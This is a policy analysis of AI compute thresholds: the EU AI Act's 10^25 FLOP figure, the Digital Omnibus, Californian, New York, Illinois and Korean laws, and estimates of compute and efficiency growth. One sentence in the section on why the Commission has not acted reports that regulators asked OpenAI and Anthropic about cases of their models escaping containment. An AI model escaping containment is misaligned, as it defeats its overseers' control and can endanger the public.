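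The Commission has a separate power, in Article 52(4), to update the criteria in Annex XIII. It could use this power to give more weight to measures other than compute, but the change would apply only when it designates models individually.

These limits matter because some critics want more than a higher threshold. heise online's *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules* reports that the German government wants to look beyond computing power. *AI Act Simplification* (2025), a paper from the German digital industry association Bitkom, calls for regularly scheduled revisions of the thresholds until a capability-based test can replace them in the long term.

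### The terms of the power

After the Commission adopts a new threshold, Parliament and the Council have three months to object under Article 97, and either can extend this by another three. Both periods are a month longer than usual. If neither extends the deadline, a new threshold could apply about four months after the Commission publishes a draft, including four weeks for public comment.

The Commission holds the power for five years from August 1, 2024. It must report on its use of the power at least nine months before the period ends, so by about the start of November 2028. The power then renews automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council objects. Either can also revoke the power at any time, but revocation would not undo any change the Commission had already made to the threshold.

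None of these dates requires the Commission to review the 10^25 threshold. The Act does require it to consider every year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that Article 51(3) also has no formula for adjusting the threshold automatically.

The Commission's failure to update the compute threshold would be hard to challenge in court, because the Act sets no deadline for doing so. A member state can sue the Commission for failing to act, and Sweden won such a case in 2015 over hormone-disrupting chemicals. But the law in that case required the Commission to adopt scientific criteria by December 2013, so Sweden only had to show that the deadline had passed. A member state suing over the compute threshold would have to prove that a new one had become necessary. A company probably could not bring such a case, because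 it can generally sue only over the Commission's failure to address a decision to it.

### Two years of requests

MLex, a regulatory news service, reported that the French government, in a paper dated January 20, 2025, called for an urgent review and a new threshold by August 2, when developers' duties would begin. France is home to Mistral, Europe's best-known developer of large models.

The date passed without a change, but the Commission seemed to be preparing one. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported on July 30 that the Commission would brief member states on its plans on September 18. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies. Some experts, including Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has warned prominently about the dangers of advanced AI, also supported revising the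 threshold and giving developers a way to rebut the classification. The Commission preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider plan to simplify EU digital law.

The Commission published that plan in November without including the threshold. The technology lobby CCIA, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, complained to Euronews (2025) that the Commission had missed a chance to raise an "outdated compute threshold".

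In February 2026 the Commission ranked its remaining work under the Act in an internal note. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* that the criteria for designating models had moved down the list. The headline of LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), a summary of the same note, includes a review of the compute threshold among the priorities. The two accounts are compatible if the criteria Bertuzzi mentions are those in Annex XIII, which the Commission changes under its other power.

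Bertuzzi wrote in April 2026, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that experts and governments had urged an update to the threshold but the Commission had not committed to one. By then the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, had published studies on compute thresholds and on other possible measures, such as how many people a model reaches. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, published the same month as Bertuzzi's article, cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically.

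The compute threshold is still 10^25 in the text of July 27, 2026. The scientific panel that advises on the rules for general-purpose models was formed in June 2026 and first met in person on November 23. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, members discussed model evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control. The listed topics did not include the compute threshold, but the panel could still suggest it for future work.

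### How many models exceed the threshold

Researchers can only estimate how many models have passed 10^25 FLOP, because developers often keep their training compute secret. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) put the number at about 20 in February 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) put it at about 30 in April, including two above 10^26 FLOP.

Figures for 2026 are less reliable. Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026), a company blog, cites the research group Epoch AI as showing that the number had more than doubled to over 30. But *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, which also used Epoch AI's data, had already found about 30 a year earlier. The blog may have relayed an old count or one based on a narrower definition. Bertuzzi wrote in April that observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the coming months.

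*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* also extrapolates to the end of 2028.

| Training compute | Models in April 2025 | Forecast for end of 2028 (median) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| More than 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

According to the paper, these are not forecasts of how many models the Act will cover, because some of the counted models will never reach the European market and the Act may cover others that the count misses.

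The forecast supports the complaint that 10^25 will stop singling out a few leading models. It also suggests that France's remedy of a single increase would work for only a few years. If the median is right, almost three times as many models will exceed 10^26 at the end of 2028 as exceeded 10^25 in April 2025.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* also tested a relative threshold, which covers every model whose training compute is within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. It would capture a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. But a developer could not apply this rule without knowing how much compute its competitors had used, which they have good reason to hide. The Commission could solve this problem by publishing an updated figure every year.

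### The statute changed first

The Digital Omnibus on AI is the Commission's plan to simplify the AI Act. The Commission proposed it on November 19, 2025, and Parliament and the Council agreed on a text on May 7, 2026 (Fazlioglu, *Rewriting the rules of AI*). Parliament approved it on June 16 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The Council approved it on June 29, and the law took effect on July 27, about eight months after the proposal.

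The final text of the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) makes dozens of changes but leaves the compute threshold alone. Its amendments go from Article 50 straight to Article 56, skipping Article 51, which sets the threshold. It rewrites parts of Article 97 to add new powers to the list, but keeps the same terms for the power in Article 51(3).

France had tried, without success, to get the number into this law. In February it proposed replacing 10^25 with 10^26 in Article 51(2) itself, according to a compilation of governments' comments by the Council of the EU (2026). France argued that the existing threshold no longer reflected the state of the art and put heavy duties on models without a "proven systemic risk".

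Parliament and the Council moved quickly because the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems were due to apply on August 2, 2026. These rules cover systems such as those that companies use to screen job applicants, and the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late. Without an amendment, companies would have had duties they did not know how to meet. Congress postponed the American car standards in 1977 for much the same reason.

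Ignoring the 10^25 threshold would have had no comparable consequence. Lawmakers may also have thought they didn't need to address it, since the Commission could change it at any time. If so, the ease of changing the threshold helped keep it out of the one revision that was under way.

### The guideline figure of 10^23

The Commission also uses a compute figure to decide whether a model is general-purpose. The Act gives no number, so the Commission set one in its guidelines, which do not bind the courts. In its April 2025 consultation, it suggested 10^22 FLOP for models that generate text or images. The final guidelines, published that July, raised the figure to 10^23 FLOP for models that can generate language or turn text into images or video.

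The final threshold of 10^23 FLOP exempts many small models that the draft's threshold of 10^22 would have covered. The Act's preamble suggests that a model with a billion parameters and a large amount of training data is general enough to count. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, a word or part of a word. A model of that size would therefore pass 10^22 FLOP after about 1.7 trillion tokens and 10^23 after about 17 trillion.

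The Commission made this tenfold change in about three months, without asking Parliament or the Council. But the lower figure was only a draft, on which no company had relied, and the Commission needed a final figure before August 2, when the duties for general-purpose models were due to start. Revising 10^23 will be a better test of how easily guidance changes.

| Number or rule | Kind of text | Who must agree to a change | What has happened |
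|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP for systemic risk | Statute, with delegated power | Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | No change by July 2026, 18 months after France's request |
| Starting dates for high-risk rules | Statute | Parliament and the Council | Postponed about 8 months after the Commission's proposal |
| 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models | Guidance | Commission | Raised from 10^22 between draft and final text, in about 3 months |

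Guidance can also affect which models reach the Act's threshold, because the guidelines explain which computation counts towards 10^25. The Commission could take some models below the threshold without amending the Act by counting less computation, for example less of what is used to generate synthetic training data. The US Energy Department did something similar with showerheads when it could not change the limit on water flow.

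Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes responsible for the result if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. In its comments on the Omnibus, Germany asked for that fraction to be written into the Act and suggested Article 53. This would have given companies more certainty, but lawmakers would have had to keep a second compute figure up to date. Lawmakers left Article 53 unchanged.

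### Why the Commission has not acted

The Commission has not sent Parliament or the Council a new threshold, so neither can have blocked one. The Commission alone is responsible for the delay, as the NRC's commissioners were when they declined to revise the worker dose limit.

The Commission is short of staff. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models, just before the Commission's enforcement powers began. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reported further criticism in October of the pace and resources of enforcement. The Omnibus added work by making the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, solely responsible for many AI systems that developers build on their own models. It also promised the office "adequate resources" but gave no figure.

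But a lack of staff is only part of the explanation. In the same two years the Commission wrote the guidelines and drafted the Omnibus, both of which took far more work than a delegated act on one number is likely to need. A small team also has a good reason to want a higher threshold, because it would have fewer models to supervise. If 165 models pass 10^25 by the end of 2028 and all of them reach Europe, there will be more than four models for each member of the 2026 team.

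Another explanation is that few companies suffered from the wait. The Commission could not fine anyone under these rules before August 2026. The largest American developers would gain little from a threshold of 10^26, since their leading models would soon pass it too. A higher threshold would mainly help smaller developers and large developers' less powerful models. American computer makers had much more to lose from an outdated export threshold.

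Those who want a change also disagree about what it should be. France wants a threshold of 10^26, the German government wants criteria other than compute, and Bitkom wants a schedule. If the Commission expects to replace the compute measure in a few years, it has less reason to revise the threshold now. But replacing the measure could take longer than that, since American officials took more than ten years to replace MTOPS.

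Raising the threshold has probably become less politically attractive since the summer of 2026. By November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every case in which their models had escaped containment, and it would be awkward to propose releasing dozens of models from safety duties at the same time. But this cannot explain why the Commission did not act in 2025.

I think the missing deadline is the most important of these. The Commission produced its guidelines before a fixed date, and lawmakers passed the Omnibus before another. In both cases, companies would have faced unclear or impossible duties if the institutions had been late. Article 51(3) calls for amendments when "necessary", but sets no deadline and no consequence for failing to act.

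### The case for keeping 10^25

The Commission may also be right to leave the threshold at 10^25 FLOP. Algorithms have improved since 2023, so a developer can now get more from that amount of compute than OpenAI got from a similar amount when it trained GPT-4. These gains weaken the argument for raising the threshold, which assumes that a model trained with 10^25 FLOP is now ordinary and therefore safe. The unchanged threshold covers more capable models than its drafters had in mind, and in that sense it already accounts for algorithmic improvement, one of the two developments named in Article 51(3).

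A threshold that is too low also does limited damage, because a developer can rebut the presumption under Article 52. That procedure is meant for the kind of model France complained about, one with no proven systemic risk. But it is slow and uncertain for the developer, and the word "exceptionally" suggests that the Commission will not accept many rebuttals. The Commission could fix this by stating in its guidelines what evidence it would accept, which would help developers of harmless models without exempting dangerous ones from the presumption.

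If the threshold rose to 10^26, models between 10^25 and 10^26 would leave the class unless the Commission found high-impact capabilities by other means or designated them individually. A team of 36 could probably do this for only a few models. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* reports the criticism that developers have an incentive to stay just below any threshold without making their models safer. With a threshold of 10^26, they could build considerably more capable models and still stay below it.

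Companies value a stable number too. They decide on a training run months ahead, and some have already set up the evaluations and incident reporting that the Act requires. Bertuzzi describes a choice between adapting to the market and keeping the law predictable. A fixed schedule like the one Bitkom proposes would give companies some of both, since they would know when the number might change.

The main weakness of this case is that the Commission has not had to make it. Unlike EPA after a review of its air limits, the Commission can keep 10^25 without deciding whether a change is necessary, so outsiders cannot tell whether it weighed these arguments or had other work to do.

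## Compute thresholds in American and Korean AI law

American and Korean lawmakers chose a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. The figure has appeared in a presidential order, an export rule, three state statutes and a Korean decree. Because the number is the same in each, differences in what happened to it come from the legal texts and the politics around them. Nobody has revised it yet. Two of the texts no longer apply, and the oldest of the others took effect only in January 2026, so most of the evidence is about who was given the power to change the number, and little is about how they used it.

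### A placeholder and an export rule

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, required companies to report to the government on the most powerful AI models they were training. It described these models broadly as ones that could seriously threaten security or public health, for example by making it much easier for amateurs to build biological weapons. It left the technical definition to the Commerce Department, which was to update it "as needed on a regular basis". *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that, until the department acted, the order set the threshold at 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

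On paper this was the most flexible American arrangement, because the department could replace the measure as well as the number. In September 2024 it proposed a reporting rule that kept the threshold at 10^26. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day he took office.

The order had lasted less than 15 months. Maldonado writes in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that no model on the market exceeded 10^26 when Biden signed the order, and that the first to do so was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. By that account, the threshold disappeared a month before anyone released a model above it, although companies also had to report models they were still planning or training.

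The export rule lasted about four months. In its last days, the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips and model weights, the values a model learns in training. The restriction on weights set a threshold of 10^26 operations and exempted models whose weights the developer had published. Most of the rule's requirements were due to apply on May 15, 2025. On May 13, the Commerce Department, now under President Trump, announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

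Biden could adopt the placeholder, and Trump could remove it, with only a signature. Neither withdrawal was a revision, because the new administration objected to the regulation itself, not to 10^26 in particular. The two cases show that a number in an easily changed text is vulnerable to a change of government. They provide little evidence about whether officials would have kept the number up to date, since officials had hardly any time to try.

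The placeholder threshold is still in use, although the order that set it is no longer in force. California's legislators copied the number, New York and Illinois followed California, and South Korea's science ministry cited the American figure when it chose its own. The EPA's radon level spread in a similar way and then became hard to change.

### The power that California's lawmakers took out

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and comparable harms. Until 2027, it would have covered models trained using more than 10^26 operations, at a computing cost of more than $100 million.

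Two papers from the Institute for Law & AI disagree about whether the compute figure could have been updated after that. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a state agency could have set and adjusted it. Arnold and Bernardo wrote in April 2025 that updating was "notably absent" from the final draft, apart from an adjustment for inflation.

The final text, reproduced in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, supports the first reading. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Government Operations Agency "shall issue regulations" updating the compute thresholds for training a new model and for fine-tuning an existing one. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve the regulations. If the agency missed its first deadline, the 10^26 threshold would have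 stayed in force until it acted. Arnold and Bernardo's description is right only for the dollar amounts, which would have risen only with inflation. The law firm blog Inside Global Tech also read the bill as letting the agency change the compute threshold but not the dollar threshold.

The dollar threshold would have kept cheap models outside the bill as computing prices fell, without the need for an amendment. Suppose that 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million. If computing then became ten times cheaper, a developer would have to use 10^27 operations to spend $100 million, so the bill would in effect have covered only models above 10^27. The dollar threshold would not have adjusted for better algorithms. An earlier version of the bill did so by also covering any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, but legislators dropped this test in favour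 of the cost threshold.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting in part that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. The agency could not have fixed this, because the bill let it change the numbers but not what they measured.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law that mainly requires developers to publish information. The law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer", which has heavier duties, is a company that has trained or begun training such a model and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

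An earlier version of SB 53 would also have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covered, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. In September 2025, lawmakers removed this power and told the Department of Technology to send them recommendations instead. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The analysis lists both changes among those made to answer the bill's opponents.

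CCIA, the lobby that later complained about the EU's unchanged threshold, opposed the California bill at the time unless lawmakers amended it. The analysis does not record whether CCIA asked California to drop the updating power. A company could sensibly want such a power in the EU but fear it in California, because the EU was likely to raise its threshold, while a California attorney general could have used the power to bring more companies under the law.

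### The yearly recommendation

The Department of Technology must report to the legislature by January 1, 2027, the same day on which SB 1047 would have required a regulation, and every year after that. It has to say whether and how to update three definitions: frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. In doing so it must take account of:

- similar thresholds in international standards and federal law, and it must align with a federal definition as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow
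- the views of academics, industry, open-source developers and governments
- whether a developer can tell before training or releasing a model that the law will apply
- how simple it is to work out who is covered
- whether outsiders can verify the answer.

The last three favour keeping some kind of compute threshold. A developer can estimate its training compute in advance, but cannot be sure how a model will score on a test of dangerous abilities until the model exists. Outsiders have more trouble verifying compute, but a test that the developer runs on its own unreleased model is no easier for them to check.

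SB 53 also instructs the department that "frontier model" should cover models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", which favours a higher threshold as developers use more compute. Maldonado cites a projection by Epoch AI that roughly 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, and it would be odd to describe all 200 as the frontier. Under SB 1047, the agency would instead have had to consider how much compute went into models that were reasonably likely to cause serious harm, which could have justified a lower threshold. SB 53 acknowledges in its opening findings that models behind the frontier may become dangerous, but leaves that problem to "additional legislation".

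The National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) tells businesses that the definitions "will likely expand over time". I doubt they will, because the department's instructions lean toward narrowing them and only the legislature can act on the department's recommendations.

The California Department of Technology says it invited anyone to comment on each of the three definitions through an online form until the end of May 2026, and that it may publish the responses with the commenters' names. *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the State of California's register of reports, lists a due date every January until 2039. The department had not filed its first report by August 2026.

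Arnold and Bernardo named three worries that make legislators reluctant to allow updates: sudden changes may upset companies' plans, an agency may stretch the law to cover things nobody intended, and the agency may not understand the technology. They proposed remedies such as a fixed schedule, a stated purpose, a list of criteria and a competent agency. SB 53 has the first three. The department's competence is less certain, because its ordinary work includes approving and overseeing the state government's own IT projects. With these safeguards, legislators could have let the department change the number itself at little risk of surprise, but they only gave it the power to advise.

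If the department recommends a new figure in January 2027 and the legislature adopts it that year by ordinary statute, the change would take effect on January 1, 2028. That would be fast compared with revisions to most numbers in food or radiation law, but it will happen only if legislators want to reopen SB 53. Congress acted on the scientific advice about pesticides only after a court had made the old rule burdensome for farmers. There may be no comparable pressure in California, because a compute threshold that is too low means only some extra paperwork for a large developer.

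SB 53 does not index its $500 million threshold for inflation, although SB 1047 indexed its dollar amounts. If prices rise by 3 percent a year, $500 million will be worth about $372 million in today's money after ten years, so the law will gradually cover smaller companies. The department can recommend a correction to that figure, but its yearly duty does not extend to the definition of a catastrophic risk, which starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident.

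### New York, Illinois and Congress

A legislature can change a statute within months when it has already agreed on the change with the governor, as New York's did with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. According to a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the legislature passed the act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19 after lawmakers agreed to amend it. They introduced the amendment on January 6, 2026, and she signed it on March 27, fourteen weeks after signing the original.

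The first version combined a compute threshold with a requirement that training cost at least $100 million, and it also covered distilled models, which learn from the output of a larger one. These features addressed weaknesses of a plain compute threshold by excluding cheap models and including small but capable ones. The amendment removed both when it replaced New York's definitions with California's, but it gave companies the same definition in both states. The amended act applies from January 1, 2027.

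DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, notes that New York gave its regulator broad rulemaking power, unlike California. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, a new office in the Department of Financial Services may adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". That clause probably does not let the office replace the 10^26 threshold, because a rule setting a different number would contradict the statute instead of implementing it. EPA lost in the Supreme Court on much the same point when it rewrote the Clean Air Act's tonnage triggers. New York's office has more room to specify how developers should count their compute, which could move some models across the threshold.

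New York's office must also publish a yearly report from January 2028, including "recommended updates to this article, if any". The office doesn't have to mention the definitions in it, whereas California's department must consider them every year.

Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The act uses the same two figures, 10^26 and $500 million. The version that passed the state senate (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*) follows New York in calling for a yearly report with any recommended updates, starting in January 2029. A competing bill (Illinois General Assembly, *AI Safety Measures Act*) had a stronger provision, which would have required a state department to review the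 definitions and recommend changes, as in California, but the bill went back to committee in May.

The three laws together amount to a national standard, according to DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), since a developer of advanced models will do business in all three states. This makes the compute threshold easier to lower than to raise. If California raised its threshold to 10^27, a company with a model at 5 × 10^26 would still have to comply in New York and Illinois, so the change would give it little relief unless those two legislatures also agreed to raise theirs. Lowering California's threshold to 10^25 would immediately impose new duties on companies with models between 10^25 and the current threshold, whatever the other states did.

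Congress could replace all three numbers at once. Maldonado reports that the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft in the House of Representatives, also uses 10^26. If Congress adopted it and left California's law standing, the state's Department of Technology would have to align with the federal definition as far as SB 53's purposes allow. The federal number would match California's existing one, which came from a federal order that is no longer in force. Maldonado sees no strong technical basis for the figure and wants Congress to have a federal centre develop a capability-based definition and update it regularly.

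The state thresholds might also disappear without a replacement. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). He repealed Biden's placeholder by signing an order, but he needs a court ruling or an act of Congress to override a state statute.

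### South Korea's decree

South Korea's AI Basic Act imposes safety duties on AI systems trained with more computation than a threshold set by presidential decree. The president and cabinet can therefore change the threshold without a vote in the National Assembly, but dropping training compute as the measure would require amending the Act.

*AI Basic Act Update* (2026), by the Seoul law firm Shin & Kim, confirms that the Act and its enforcement decree took effect on January 22, 2026. The decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations or more, and the system must also use cutting-edge technology and be likely to have a broad and significant effect on people's fundamental rights. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, an American government guide for exporters, lists the same three criteria. A company whose system meets all three must identify, assess and reduce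 risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to manage those risks, and send the results to the science minister.

The extra conditions limit the harm from an outdated number. Once models trained with more than 10^26 operations become ordinary, they will no longer be cutting-edge and will leave the category without an amendment to the decree. However, a dangerous model trained with fewer operations will still be exempt. The conditions also make coverage less predictable, because a company can count operations more easily than it can judge whether its technology is cutting-edge. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* describes the current category as a very limited set of advanced models.

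The government took only ten weeks to turn the published draft of the decree into a binding rule. Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* records that the science ministry held a public consultation from November 12 to December 22, 2025, and that the president signed the decree on January 21. Yoo (2025), in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*, reported that the ministry heard objections about definitions and safety duties, among other things, but kept the text largely as drafted.

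The ministry has since shown that it can amend the decree about as fast. In a Korean-language note, Shin & Kim (2026) describe changes that the ministry published on May 21, 2026, and planned to bring into force on July 21. The changes cover matters such as public procurement and which groups have poor access to AI. In both rounds the ministry was working towards a date that the National Assembly had set, because parts of the statute could not operate without the decree. The compute figure has no such date, so the ministry could propose a new figure in any month, but the European Commission has been equally free to replace 10^25 and has not done so.

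Companies have little reason to press for a change yet. The ministry has promised a grace period of at least a year, during which it will investigate or fine companies only in exceptional cases such as a loss of life. It is still working out what the safety duties involve. In August 2026 the software industry association BSA (2026) asked the ministry to postpone a more detailed notice on how to fulfil these duties until the government had finished revising the Act.

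### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

Under SB 53, the 10^26 figure helps determine which companies have duties, but each large developer sets its own threshold for when a model is too dangerous to release. The developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining, among other things, how it decides whether a model has capabilities that could cause a catastrophe and what precautions it then takes. For example, a company might say that a model needs tighter security once it can give a biology student substantial help in making a weapon.

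A company can change these thresholds at any time, without anyone's approval or a waiting period. It must review its framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

| Instrument | Number | Who can change it | Review date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 (10^23 for biological models) | Commerce Department or the president | "As needed on a regular basis" | Revoked January 2025 |
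| Export rule on chips and model weights | 10^26 | Commerce Department | No fixed date | Withdrawn May 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26 and $100 million of computing | State agency, with a board's approval (compute figure only) | Yearly from January 2027 | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26; $500 million of revenue for heavier duties | Legislature and governor | Yearly advice, first due January 1, 2027 | In force since January 2026 |
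| New York RAISE Act | Same as SB 53 | Legislature and governor | Yearly report from January 2028; advice on updates optional | Applies from January 2027 |
| Illinois act | Same as SB 53 | Legislature and governor | Yearly report from January 2029; advice on updates optional | Applies from January 2027, with main duties from 2028 |
| South Korean decree | 10^26, plus two other conditions | President and cabinet | No fixed date known | In force since January 2026, with fines mostly suspended |
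| Company frameworks under SB 53 | Chosen by each company | The company | At least yearly | Required since January 2026 |

The published thresholds have legal force while they last. SB 53 requires a company to comply with its own framework, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's act allows up to $3 million for a repeat violation. But a company that expects its next model to cross a threshold can amend the framework first and then comply with the new version. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives some protection against a dishonest justification for the change, but a weak justification is lawful if it is honest.

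There are good reasons to let companies revise these thresholds quickly. They know their models best, and tests of dangerous capabilities change so often that a figure fixed by statute could become useless within months. A developer that discovers a new danger can also tighten its framework the same day. But a company has the strongest reason to loosen a threshold when a valuable new model is about to cross it.

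American presidents sent Congress justifications for raising the computer export threshold, and every increase took effect despite GAO's criticism. That is a discouraging precedent for SB 53, which does not even provide for an auditor. The law relies on employees, journalists and rival companies to read a company's justification and object, and the company may redact parts of it to protect trade secrets or security.

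From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have complied with the state's rules on frameworks, which include following their own framework and publishing any changes to it. The audits should expose a company that quietly ignores its own thresholds, but the law sets no minimum standard for those thresholds, so an auditor would have no legal basis for calling them too lax. A bill in the New York State Senate, in committee since May 2026, would require the state's regulator to set minimum standards for company frameworks and review them every year.

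## How revision time compares with the speed of change in AI

EPA has kept the same radon figure since 1986, and radon itself has not changed in that time. A compute threshold goes out of date faster, because the largest training runs keep growing and developers keep getting more out of the same compute. How much a slow revision matters depends on how fast these two changes happen.

### Estimates of the two growth rates

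Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on November 5, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (with a 90 percent range of four to six times), doubling every 5.2 months. Two well-known models roughly fit this estimate. Google's Gemini Ultra, the largest model of 2023, took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and xAI's Grok 4, released 19 months later, took about ten times as much, which is a little over fourfold growth a year.

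Researchers know much less about efficiency. Measuring it requires knowing the compute that went into each model, its capability and its release date, and developers often keep the compute figure secret. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold improvement each year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute that warns of catastrophic risks from AI, gives a best guess of 20-fold a year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 200.

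In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, February 2026), Anson Ho compared these and other estimates and arrived at a rough guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50. Ho's figure includes post-training, the later stages in which developers refine a model, which most earlier estimates captured poorly.

Some of the disagreement comes from the methods. One method picks a level of capability and tracks which model reaches it with the least training compute, but this often leaves only a handful of models to compare. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that rate held for a year, the gain would be more than 200 million times. Another method fits a statistical model to many systems at once. Some versions assume that all developers are equally efficient at any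 given time, but *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that developers differ by up to 61 times in the compute they need for the same capability.

### Six months, two years and seven years

Suppose the largest training runs grow by a factor of *g* each year, and revising a threshold takes *T* years. By the time the new threshold applies, the ratio of the largest runs to the old threshold will have grown by a factor of *g^T*. If efficiency improves by a factor of *a* each year, a capability that took *C* operations when the revision began will then take only *C / a^T*.

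The table uses Epoch AI's estimate for *g* and Ho's for *a*, with their ranges in brackets. Six months is about how long the President had to wait after reporting a new computer export threshold to Congress. Two years is how long the European Commission had held its power over the 10^25 threshold by July 2026 without using it. Seven years is slightly less than OSHA takes, on average, to issue a standard.

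| Revision time | Growth of the largest training runs | Fall in compute needed for a fixed capability | New cost of a capability that first took 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 2.2 times (2 to 2.4) | 3.2 times (1.4 to 7.1) | About 3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Two years | 25 times (16 to 36) | 100 times (4 to 2,500) | 10^24 FLOP |
| Seven years | About 78,000 times (16,000 to 280,000) | 10 million times (128 to about 780 billion) | 10^19 FLOP |

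A six-month delay in revising a compute threshold does little harm. The threshold drifts by a factor of two or three in that time, much less than the 61-fold differences in efficiency between developers. Even an up-to-date threshold would correspond to very different capabilities at different companies, so cutting the revision time from six months to three would gain very little. After two years, the central estimate of the efficiency drift is larger than those differences, and the threshold has begun to cover a different set of models.

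The seven-year figures mainly show that nobody can extrapolate that far. Epoch AI estimates that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, the cost of a training run would rise from $100 million today to more than $640 billion in seven years. Growth may slow well before then. According to Epoch AI, longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in compute since 2018. It also says that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and that developers will probably reach that length around 2027. They could compensate by using more chips.

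Ho also doubts that efficiency can have grown tenfold a year for long. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the later model would be about a million times more efficient, although the two use fairly similar algorithms. Better training data probably explains part of the improvement. Some techniques also help more in larger runs. In one experiment, replacing an older type of neural network with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, improved efficiency by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10^16. If gains like these account for much of the measured progress, efficiency will improve more slowly once training runs stop growing.

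Seven years is far too long even on the slower estimate. If the compute requirement halves every 8.4 months, it falls by a factor of 1,024 in seven years. A capability that first took 10^26 FLOP would then take about 10^23, the level at which the European Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose. A thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, could do that computation in a little over a day.

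### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation leaves out the compute a model uses once it is running. Epoch AI researchers estimated that the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, gained as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times the training compute. Running a model is also getting cheaper. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that better algorithms alone cut the price of reaching a fixed score on graduate-level science questions by a factor of about 3.2 each year.

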